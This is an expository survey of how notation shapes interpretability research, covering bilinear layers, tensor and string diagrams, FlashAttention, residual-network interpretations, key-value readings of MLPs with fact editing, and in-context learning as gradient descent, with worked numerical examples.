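A bilinear layer computes $(Wx)\odot(Vx)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the weights form a fixed array with three indices, $B_{ajk}=W_{aj}V_{ak}$. The layer is nonlinear, but a tensor diagram can show it exactly, as one box joined to two copies of $x$.

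Judging by the dates, the diagrams did not lead people to bilinear layers. Machine learning researchers had used versions of these layers since 2007, and in 2020 Noam Shazeer found that they worked well in transformers. Sharkey (2023) proposed them to interpretability researchers in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, about nine months before Taylor's introduction, and wrote the argument in index notation.

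Sharkey wanted to extend the 2021 framework to MLP layers. He credits conversations with Trenton Bricken for starting his search for layers he could describe with "higher order tensors". In a one-layer model, each of the two copies of $x$ can come directly from the embedding or through any attention head. With 12 heads, there are $13^2=169$ terms, each a product of known matrices and attention weights.

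This is good evidence for the agenda claim, since Sharkey looked for a different kind of network because of a gap in one formalism. But he was attracted to multilinear algebra, which he did not need the diagrams to use.

### Reading a layer from its weights

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) took up Sharkey's suggestion, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed it further, with Sharkey as a co-author. They pick a direction in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5, and combine the weights into a symmetric matrix $Q$ for that direction. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then give

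$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

This is an equivalent reformulation, and finding the eigenvectors requires no input data.

One circuit they found handles negation. Let $n$ measure the presence of a word like "not", and let $b$ measure how strongly the model expects a negative word such as "bad". A feature that should be active only when both are present could compute

$$nb=\tfrac14(n+b)^2-\tfrac14(n-b)^2.$$

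If $n$ and $b$ are both 1, the result is 1. If only one of them is 1, the two squares cancel and the result is 0. The formula has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, a feature that favours words like "good" after "not" had two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in larger models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75 when the features were active.

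Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels, which was whether an image of a digit resembled one particular "1" or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task, which made the problem easier in one important respect. The new network's top eigenvector revealed the target image.

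Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. A small language model with the popular SwiGLU activation needed 6% less training data than a bilinear version to reach the same loss, but there was almost no difference between them for equal training time. The researchers also gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, which raised its loss by about 0.05 after brief retraining.

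The method depends less on data than most, but in deep models the researchers took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which need data. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, so how simple a feature appears depends partly on how well the autoencoder was trained.

All these results came from what Pearce and colleagues call "conventional notation", and they cite neither Penrose nor Taylor.

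### A deep network as a tree

The diagrams became more important when the researchers moved from one bilinear layer to several. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stack the layers into what they call a χ-net. Each layer needs two copies of its input, so a three-layer network unfolds into a tree with eight copies of the original input at the bottom. All the copying happens before the tree, and everything inside the tree is multilinear.

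This lets the researchers use the freedom to insert a matrix and its inverse on every wire. Their algorithm, ODT, first uses that freedom to put the boxes into a standard form, then ranks the directions on each wire by how much they contribute to the whole network's output and discards the least important. ODT adapts a method that mathematicians published in 2009 and 2010 for tree-shaped tensor networks.

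They tested ODT on a three-layer network that recognizes house numbers in photographs. ODT could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. They also found that about 90% of the weight in the first two layers (measured by its norm) was in terms that multiply an input by a constant, which makes those layers nearly linear. Most of the complicated interactions were in the last layer. The network's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network and 23% for a purely linear model.

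A simpler method that decomposes each layer separately did not reveal this structure. The wires effectively used between 83 and 229 dimensions each when measured with that method, and between 2 and 13 when measured with ODT.

This is the best candidate for a finding that researchers first made with tensor diagrams. The researchers describe the copying step as "a purely diagrammatic manipulation", and drawing the copies separately shows the tree that the algorithm needs. But the algorithm produces the result, and the same tree could be written with indices. The comparison with the simpler method shows the value of analysing all the layers together, and it would have come out the same in any notation. It also covers only one small network, so it doesn't establish that early layers are nearly linear in general.

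In his blog post *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), Dooms calls the diagrams "genuinely extremely helpful" and says he finds index notation impossible to comprehend even with extensive experience. He also complains that an existing introduction for interpretability researchers, probably Taylor's, puts too little emphasis on structure and algorithms. His account is strong personal testimony for the claim about effort, though he is an enthusiast for the diagrams.

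Bilinear layers, then, apparently led Dooms to the diagrams. The diagrams in the χ-net paper also have a different source from Taylor's, since the paper cites a textbook on quantum theory by Coecke and Aleks Kissinger. *Tensor Networks*, a chapter of an online tutorial on these networks, cites the same textbook.

### Features with curved boundaries

A drawback of χ-nets is that engineers have to build them specially. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the internal vectors of ordinary language models. It grew out of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025).

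A feature in a standard sparse autoencoder is a direction $w$, and it is active when $w\cdot x$ is large enough. Adding two such features only gives another direction. A bilinear autoencoder uses squares instead, and combinations of squares can describe curved regions. For two directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, the points where $(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$ has a fixed value form an ellipse in the plane of those directions. Subtracting one square from the other gives a hyperbola, which can pick out vectors with a lot of the first direction and little of the second. A drawback is that the autoencoder can't distinguish a vector from its opposite, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same squares.

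In the language model Qwen 3.5, one combined feature covers years. Another responds to words connected with the United States and contains visible clusters of meaning. The researchers picked these examples by hand, but also report that combined features systematically reduced the error in reconstructing the model's vectors. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape found the same overall subspace but divided it into different features, so the individual features partly reflect the method.

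Other researchers had already found multidimensional structures in language models by different means. Bilinear autoencoders add a way to calculate a feature's shape directly from its weights. They also change what researchers look for, from single active directions to groups of directions that vary together. This change fits the agenda claim, but it comes from using squares, and the paper's main formulas are in ordinary matrix notation.

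## What have string diagrams and category theory added to interpretability?

A box in a tensor network diagram always stands for an array of numbers. A string diagram leaves open what each box stands for, so a researcher can study a model's wiring separately from what each part computes. Category theory, the mathematics behind string diagrams, makes this separation precise. Since 2024, several groups have used it to define what an explanation of a neural network is, or to work with network designs.

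### Wiring and meaning

Consider a small program that decides whether to lend someone money:

`(income, debt)—[f]—w—[g]—(decision)`

The drawing is the program's syntax. It shows that box $f$ turns an income and a debt into some quantity $w$, and that box $g$ turns $w$ into a decision. The semantics gives the rule for each box. For example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, $f$ might subtract the debt from the income, and $g$ might approve the loan if $w$ is above 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 would then have $w=15$ and get the loan. Another programmer could keep the drawing but make $f$ and $g$ two layers of a neural network, with $w$ a list of 50 numbers.

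The map from syntax to semantics is a functor. It assigns a meaning to every wire and box, and it has to respect the way they fit together:

$$[\![\,f\text{ then }g\,]\!]=[\![f]\!]\text{ then }[\![g]\!].$$

The double brackets stand for "the meaning of". The meaning of a whole diagram therefore depends only on its boxes and how they connect. Piedeleu and Zanasi compare this to programming languages, where a computer scientist can prove something about every program by checking the basic instructions and the ways of combining them. For instance, if every box is linear, any diagram that joins them end to end or side by side is also linear.

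### Which models count as interpretable?

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024; XAI stands for explainable AI), Tull, Lorenz and colleagues at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, including Coecke, built a definition of interpretability on this separation. Their compositional model consists of a list of wires and boxes, a kind of process for the boxes to represent, and a functor between the two. The processes can be ordinary functions, probabilities or quantum operations. They use these diagrams to draw decision trees, linear models, neural networks, transformers, causal models and several models of language.

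An interpretation attaches human concepts to the model in two ways. The abstract interpretation labels parts of the diagram, so $w$ might be "money left over". The concrete interpretation labels the values those parts contain, so $w=15$ might be "15,000 dollars left over". The two must agree, so labelling $w$ "the applicant's age" would be wrong, because $f$ computes an amount of money. An interpretation can also be partial, leaving some parts unlabelled.

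Linear models, decision trees and causal models whose wires stand for known variables all count as compositionally interpretable. So does DisCoCirc, a way of modelling text in which the wiring follows the grammar. Tull and colleagues can also draw transformers, but these don't count because their attention heads "typically lack any prior interpretation". A researcher who identifies an induction head has in effect supplied one of the missing interpretations, but the definition includes no method for finding them.

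Models that qualify allow explanations that a typical neural network does not. If no path in the diagram leads from one wire to another, the first cannot influence the second. In most neural networks every input connects to every output, so this argument rules nothing out. A more ambitious kind of explanation rewrites the diagram step by step. Suppose a text says that Alice is with Bob and that Bob is in the garden, and the model follows the rule that if X is in or with Y, the answer to "Where is X?" is the answer to "Where is Y?", or Y itself if Y is a place. Applying the rule twice turns "Where is Alice?" into "the garden", which proves that the model will give this answer. But researchers must first build the rule into the model or show that the trained model follows it. Tull and colleagues describe learning such structure from data as a difficult problem for future work.

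### Two explanations that have to agree

Ward Gauderis and Thomas Dooms, who had worked together on the χ-net, carried these ideas over to ordinary trained networks. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write the agreement between the two kinds of label as

$$I_S=I_C\circ[\![\cdot]\!].$$

$I_S$ explains a box by its place in the diagram, and $I_C$ by what it computes. Two networks that get the same answers by different methods would receive the same explanation if a researcher used only $I_C$. With only $I_S$, the researcher could label a box "negation detector" without ever checking whether it detects negation.

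Agreement is not enough, since "a mathematical function" is a correct label for every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also measure explanations by their length in bits:

$$L(\text{behaviour})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation}).$$

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second measures its faithfulness by the length of the corrections a reader would still need to reproduce what the model does. If the loan program approved everyone with $w$ above 10, with a few exceptions, "approves above 10" would be short but would need a correction for each exception. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the sum. The limit applies to every box the explanation covers, so an explanation that gets the right final answer through the wrong steps fails.

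Complexity is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with an upper bound:

$$L(\text{explanation})\le L^{\text{rep}}+L^{\text{int}}.$$

$L^{\text{rep}}$ is the length of a written description of the wiring and the contents of the boxes, which a computer can calculate. $L^{\text{int}}$ is the effort needed to connect what the boxes compute to concepts that people have, and it varies between readers.

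### Rewiring a model without changing its function

A compressive refinement replaces a diagram with another that computes the same function and has a lower $L^{\text{rep}}$. If the match is exact, the new diagram is an equivalent reformulation, but in practice Gauderis and colleagues allow a small error. Their example is an invented linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

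| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with a wire between them | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same parts without that wire | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits by removing one wire and eight weights. The outputs stay the same, so whatever the colour part read through that wire cannot have affected its answer. A researcher using any notation could have learned this by cutting the connection and running the model. The ranking also depends partly on how many bits each box or wire takes. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact constants matter less than the direction of the comparison, which is true of the last two rows. But if each box or wire took 100 bits, the single box would need 2,348 bits and the diagram in the last row 2,500, so the undivided model would have the shortest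 description.

Researchers usually split a network into parts, describe each part and test the descriptions. Gauderis and colleagues argue more broadly that if the split is bad, the later steps can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative". Similarly, someone could describe every transistor in a computer correctly without learning that the computer is playing chess.

This is close to the exclusion claim, because the choice of boxes would determine which explanations a researcher can reach. Gauderis and colleagues list what each existing method misses, such as functions spread over several attention heads or layers. But researchers had already found these limits without category theory and had built new units in response. That history is good evidence that it matters how a model is divided, but weaker evidence that researchers need category theory to find a better division.

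The mathematical results are modest. Gauderis and colleagues prove the upper bound in a few lines from two general facts. Describing an output takes no more bits than describing the input and the procedure, and describing a whole takes no more than describing its parts and their arrangement. But lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation, because the explanation may already be shorter than the new bound. They can guarantee that compression lowers the bound only if they measure length with a code in which shorter diagrams are never harder to interpret. Finding such a code for real networks is difficult and may not be possible.

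The hope of finding one rests on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable network. Gauderis and colleagues say their proofs don't depend on it. Tull and colleagues give a reason for doubt, citing an argument by Freiesleben and colleagues that a network trained only to do well at one task has no particular need to learn human concepts. Experiments could help test the conjecture, but the 2026 paper includes none on trained networks. It suggests tensor networks as a practical way to search and cites the χ-net as early evidence.

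### From a diagram to an algorithm

Vincent Abbott's diagrams have led to more practical results, though they serve a different purpose. In *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024), he complains that papers describe their models too vaguely for anyone to rebuild them. He cites a 2019 study by Edward Raff, who could reproduce only 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and found that papers with more equations were harder to reproduce.

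Abbott's main example is the formula for attention in the 2017 transformer paper:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The formula does not say whether softmax acts on the rows or the columns of the table of scores. Suppose two tokens have the scores

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

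Working along the rows gives the first token attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Working down the columns would give it 0.73 and 0.5, which aren't valid weights because they add up to 1.23 rather than 1. Experts know to use the rows, but a newcomer has to learn that from another source.

A neural circuit diagram gives each axis of an array its own wire, labelled with the axis's size, and separates arrays with dashed lines. If a wire runs past an operation, the operation repeats for every position on that axis. In attention, the key wire goes into the softmax and the query wire runs past it, which shows that the softmax normalizes over the keys separately for each query. *Functor String Diagrams* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) explains that ordinary string diagrams rely on one main way of combining wires, which makes it hard to show both separate arrays and the axes within an array.

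In *FlashAttention on a Napkin*, Abbott and Zardini (2024) then used the diagrams to derive FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a much smaller, fast one. Standard software computes a score for every pair of tokens and repeatedly moves the scores between the two memories. FlashAttention processes the tokens in small batches and never stores the full table of scores. It gives the same output with about six times the throughput.

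This works because a head's output for one token is a fraction,

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. The program can keep running totals for the top and the bottom. Suppose the first two tokens have $e^{s}$ equal to 3 and 1 and values of 10 and 2. The totals are then $3\times10+1\times2=32$ and $3+1=4$. If a third token has $e^{s}=4$ and a value of 5, the totals become 52 and 8, and the output is 6.5. Processing all three tokens at once gives the same number.

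Abbott and Zardini prove that if a program can carry out an operation in batches along some axis, it can do the same for larger operations built around it, provided that the axis stays intact. On the diagram, an engineer only has to relabel the keys' wire with the batch size and the queries' wire with the number of queries each processor handles. This gives FlashAttention and a formula for how much data has to move. The formula predicts that storing each number in half as many bits could make attention up to four times as fast, because each number takes half as long to move and, with twice as many fitting in fast memory, the processor has to reload the data half as often.

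This is strong evidence for the effort claim, but it does not show that the old notation delayed FlashAttention. In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) point out that the method appeared five years after the transformer, although the mathematics of attention had not changed. They see this as a sign that researchers lacked a good way to understand architectures. Their argument resembles Coecke's about teleportation and has a similar weakness, because the need for the method was also growing. According to the 2024 paper, computing speed triples every two years while memory speed grows only 1.6 times. At those rates, the ratio of computing speed to memory speed would have grown almost fivefold in the five years. The running totals also need no diagram, and FlashAttention's inventors did not use this one.

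The diagrams do not yet capture everything that engineers do by hand. The third version of FlashAttention saves memory by arranging data inside the processor's matrix units in a way that the diagrams cannot represent. Abbott and Zardini also suggest that the softmax step in that version took 66% longer than the ideal, which would explain why it reached only 75% and 60% of the hardware's maximum speed at two levels of precision. They acknowledge a rival explanation and ask others to test their idea.

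By 2026, according to *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and others had also used the diagrams to develop efficient algorithms for variants of attention. The paper introduces software that turns a formal description of a model into a diagram or working code, with the large language model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. But all this concerns how to run a given design, and Abbott and Zardini say that a network's "black-box" behaviour is a separate subject from its architecture.

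### Fourteen kinds of attention

In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) came closer to a question about trained models when they asked whether the structure of an attention mechanism affects how well it works. Their string diagrams include boxes that could learn any function, and a rewrite replaces such a box with something more specific. They derived a family tree of published attention variants, starting from a very general form.

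One branch leads to linear attention, which changes what the model computes by replacing the softmax with a simpler measure of similarity. If we leave out a normalising step, its output is $(\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^\top)\,V$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function. Grouping doesn't affect the result of matrix multiplication, so $\phi(Q)\,(\phi(K)^\top V)$ gives the same output. For 1,000 tokens with 64 numbers each, this regrouping saves work, because the first grouping creates a table of a million entries and the second a table of only 4,096.

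Khatri and colleagues took five components from standard and linear attention, including one that merges two streams of data. They listed every way to combine up to five of them and used their rewrite rules to remove redundant designs. This left 14 mechanisms, including standard and linear attention. They trained small language models of one to five layers with each mechanism on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

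All 14 designs performed about equally well. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the range a single design covered when the researchers adjusted its training settings, and they saw no obvious link between structure and performance. They suggest that any sufficiently flexible way of passing information between tokens may be enough. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this a conjecture, which seems right given that the tests used small models and a single dataset. One design did slightly better than standard attention, and Khatri and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show a real difference.

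### Has the formalism revealed anything new in a trained model?

Tull's, Gauderis's and Abbott's groups do not report that category theory has uncovered any previously unknown behaviour of a trained network. The nearest thing to such a discovery is the comparison of 14 mechanisms by Khatri and colleagues, who say that their notation "critically underpinned" the work. The diagrams gave them a systematic list of designs to test, which is some support for the agenda claim. But their question was not entirely new, because two earlier models they cite, FNet and MLPMixer, had already replaced attention with quite different ways of mixing information.

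The experiment also measured how well the models predicted text but didn't examine how they did it. Two models with the same score can work differently inside. Khatri and colleagues raise the possibility that popular explanations of attention are "perhaps even locally correct" but do not explain why transformers work in general. That would leave the account of induction heads intact, because it describes what certain heads do in certain trained models and doesn't depend on whether a different design would have performed as well.

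Other proponents would answer that they had aims other than discovering behaviours. Tull and colleagues want people to build models whose parts have meanings from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions such as loans and bail. Gauderis and colleagues want a measure of explanation quality that software can optimise, so that researchers don't have to rely on rules of thumb such as preferring sparse features. Both aims are reasonable, but researchers could test the second directly by running compressive refinement on GPT-2, where they already know several circuits, and seeing whether it recovers them or finds a better division than attention heads.

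## Did writing the same network differently lead to different hypotheses?

For a few networks, different groups started from the same equations, wrote them in different ways and then ran different experiments. These cases allow a closer comparison than the record of a single formalism, which doesn't show what the same researchers would have found with another.

### One deep network or many shallow ones?

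Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks for recognising images in 2015. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so $y_i=y_{i-1}+f_i(y_{i-1})$. The usual drawing is a chain of blocks with a wire around each one. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, instead substituted each equation into the next. With two blocks, this gives

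$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big).$$

Veit et al. (2016) expanded the equation for a residual network and drew the result as a set of separate paths, which they called the unraveled view. Each path either goes through or skips each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. They proposed that a deep residual network is an ensemble of many shallower networks whose outputs combine.

This would explain why, in their initial experiments, deleting a block from a trained residual network had surprisingly little effect on its performance. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no connections around its layers, reduced performance to chance. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it, while a residual network that loses a block keeps half its paths. They seem to have found the surprising result before they drew the network this way, and *Training Very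 Deep Networks* (2015) had already described switching off single layers in highway networks, which are closely related to residual networks.

The unraveled view led to new predictions. An ensemble should get worse gradually as it loses members. When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks from a 54-block network or shuffled their order, its error rose smoothly. Deleting ten blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, apparently by mistake), but the error rate was still around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing.

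They also asked how long the useful paths were, a question that would make little sense for a chain, which has only one path. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on a path. Nearly all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. Deleting one block leaves 91% of the 5-block paths intact and 69% of the 17-block paths. They then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so training used mainly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. This is good evidence for the agenda claim, because the question came directly from the drawing.

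However, the paths are not fully separate. Suppose $y_0$ is 1, the first block multiplies its input by −2, and the second applies ReLU. The second block receives $1-2=-1$ and outputs 0. If the two paths into it were separate, its output would be ReLU(1) + ReLU(−2) = 1. The equation is exact, but calling the network an ensemble is an additional hypothesis.

### Gradual refinement

Seven months later, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the same results differently. They thought that a run of blocks all estimate the same features, with the first block producing a rough estimate and the rest improving it. On this view, deleting a block does little harm because the next one still receives a slightly worse estimate of those features. They objected that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a layer can still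 work when the layers before it change.

If the blocks work this way, their estimates should be right on average. In a 50-layer network, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups of blocks, and the estimates varied less towards the end of each group. This is fairly weak support because the network also used batch normalization, which Greff and colleagues say could itself keep the average change near zero.

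Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, got a sharper prediction by expanding the loss $\mathcal{L}$ instead of the network:

$$\mathcal{L}(h+F(h))\approx\mathcal{L}(h)+F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}.$$

When a block makes only a small change $F(h)$, training should push that change to point against the gradient, since moving that way lowers the loss. The researchers measured the angle between the change and the gradient and found this pattern, especially in later blocks. The earliest blocks often made large changes, and in two of the four designs, deleting the first block was catastrophic. The researchers suggested that both views might be partly right.

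All three papers used the same equation for a block. Expanding the network led one group to measure path lengths, and expanding the loss led another to measure angles. The two results are compatible, since a short path could contribute a small correction.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) later studied the question in language models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. They proposed four stages of processing, which include both refinement and ensembling.

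In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the explanations apart by how quickly extra layers reduce the loss. In small test networks, they found that doubling the depth should cut the depth-dependent part of the loss to about an eighth if the layers follow a smooth path of refinement, and to about half if they average out independent errors. Data from the Chinchilla language models gave a figure close to half, so Liu and colleagues favour averaging. But they can't exclude other mechanisms, and smooth refinement also gave a figure near half when training was incomplete.

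Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much layers depend on each other. If $g_1(h)$ and $g_2(h)$ are what two layers add to the stream, the part that needs both is

$$g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big)-g_2(h).$$

One measure is the size of the part that needs two layers together, divided by the size of what the second layer adds. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, this ratio rose from 0.35 before training to 0.62 at the end. For the part that needs six layers together, the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.98. Removing these joint parts hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size in all 35 comparisons.

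This is strong evidence against independent layers, but it doesn't rule out refinement. Suppose the right value is 10 and each layer closes half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the first layer adds 5 and the second adds 2.5. Without the first, the second would have added 5, so the joint part is −2.5 and the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is also 1 with three or six layers. Layers that correct a shared estimate have to depend on what earlier layers did, so a simple form of refinement would produce a high ratio.

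### MLP layers as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons. If $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of the first matrix, $v_i$ is its column of the second and $f$ is the activation function, then, without biases,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" writes the feed-forward layer as $f(xK^\top)V$. Apart from the choice of $f$, this is the formula for a neural memory, an earlier design that compares its input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The resemblance led to the conjecture that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

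Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had noticed the same resemblance in 2019, but they used it to merge MLP layers into attention layers and didn't ask what an ordinary model's memories contain. As with Dong and colleagues' path expansion, the formula alone didn't lead to the question.

Geva and colleagues picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training texts that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. This seems much more hopeful than what Elhage and colleagues found a year later, when they could rarely tell what a neuron responded to. Part of the difference may be that Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in only three of the 25 texts.

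The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the text that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons showed no match, and in the lower layers there was almost no agreement. A layer also usually doesn't act like a dictionary that looks up one entry. In at least 68% of cases, its top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it.

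### From patterns to facts

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used keys and values to edit facts. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, their method treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as the whole memory. The key $k$ is the vector of all the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value is $v=Wk$. The 2020 and 2022 versions describe the same layer, but the first suggests looking for a fact in a single neuron, and the second in a pattern that can span thousands of them.

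The second version also leads to a rule for editing. To make the key $k$ return a new value $v^*$, the smallest change to the matrix is

$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^\top}{k\cdot k}.$$

Suppose $W$ leaves vectors of two numbers unchanged, and we want the key $(1,0)$ to return $(0,1)$. The rule gives

$$W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$, but $(1,1)$ now returns $(0,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$, so an edit can damage other facts whose keys overlap with the edited one. Meng's method, ROME, uses statistics from a large body of text to limit this damage. A successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). Researchers would probably not have arrived at this method without thinking of the matrix as a memory.

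Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to a subject such as "The Space Needle" until the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". Then they restored the original vectors at one place at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. On average, the largest effects were in early and middle MLP layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in the layers where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this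 only to 94.8%.

This result calls for some caution because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation in edit success. They suggest that tracing shows where information is carried, while an edit's success depends on where a change can override that information. Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others.

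The result means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, but it doesn't contradict the key-value formula, which is exact. When Liu and colleagues repeated the Space Needle experiment on a larger model in 2026, they found an earlier group of layers that gathered information about the landmark and a later group that extracted the city. Within each group, the knowledge seemed to be spread over many layers, which fits Hase and colleagues' explanation.

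The key-value reading is still a common starting point. *MuEdit* (2026) builds a new editing method on it, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites editing and other studies as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues in its title that researchers can still learn a lot from the original neurons.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

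Different ways of writing attention have also led to different explanations of in-context learning. One explanation, induction heads, came from work that used the QK/OV notation. In December 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax and explained in-context learning as gradient descent, the standard method for training a network.

Suppose that a prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i,y_i)$ and the model has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new number $x_q$. One approach is to fit a line $y=wx$, starting from $w=0$, by taking a single step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2$. The step gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the prediction is

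$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q=\sum_i(\eta\,y_i)\,(x_i x_q).$$

On the left, a learner updates a weight and then uses it. On the right, an attention head without softmax compares the query $x_q$ with each key $x_i$ and adds up the values $\eta y_i$, each weighted by the result of its comparison.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the new input is 3. The learner's weight becomes $0.2\times(2+8)=2$, so it predicts $2\times3=6$. The attention head gives the two examples scores of 3 and 6 and values of 0.4 and 0.8, so its output is also $0.4\times3+0.8\times6=6$.

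The identity fails when softmax is restored. Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. With the original answers 2 and 4 as values, the head would then output about 3.9, and no weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with this simplified attention on many such problems. One-layer models behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent, while deeper ones did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs. Imanol Schlag and colleagues had already described the underlying algebra in 2021, when they pointed out that attention without softmax amounts to updating a small weight matrix.

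The evidence from real language models is much less favourable. Damai Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT models changed in similar ways when given examples in a prompt and when trained on those examples. Gilad Deutch and colleagues then found that untrained models got comparable similarity scores, even though they can't learn from a prompt. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that prompting and training changed LLaMA-7B's predictions differently, and that the order of the examples affected the two processes differently. Order makes no difference in the formula above, because changing it only rearranges a sum.

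Induction heads have done better in tests of this kind, but they are not a full explanation either. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova switched off the small share of heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B that acted most like induction heads, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate. Across twelve models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

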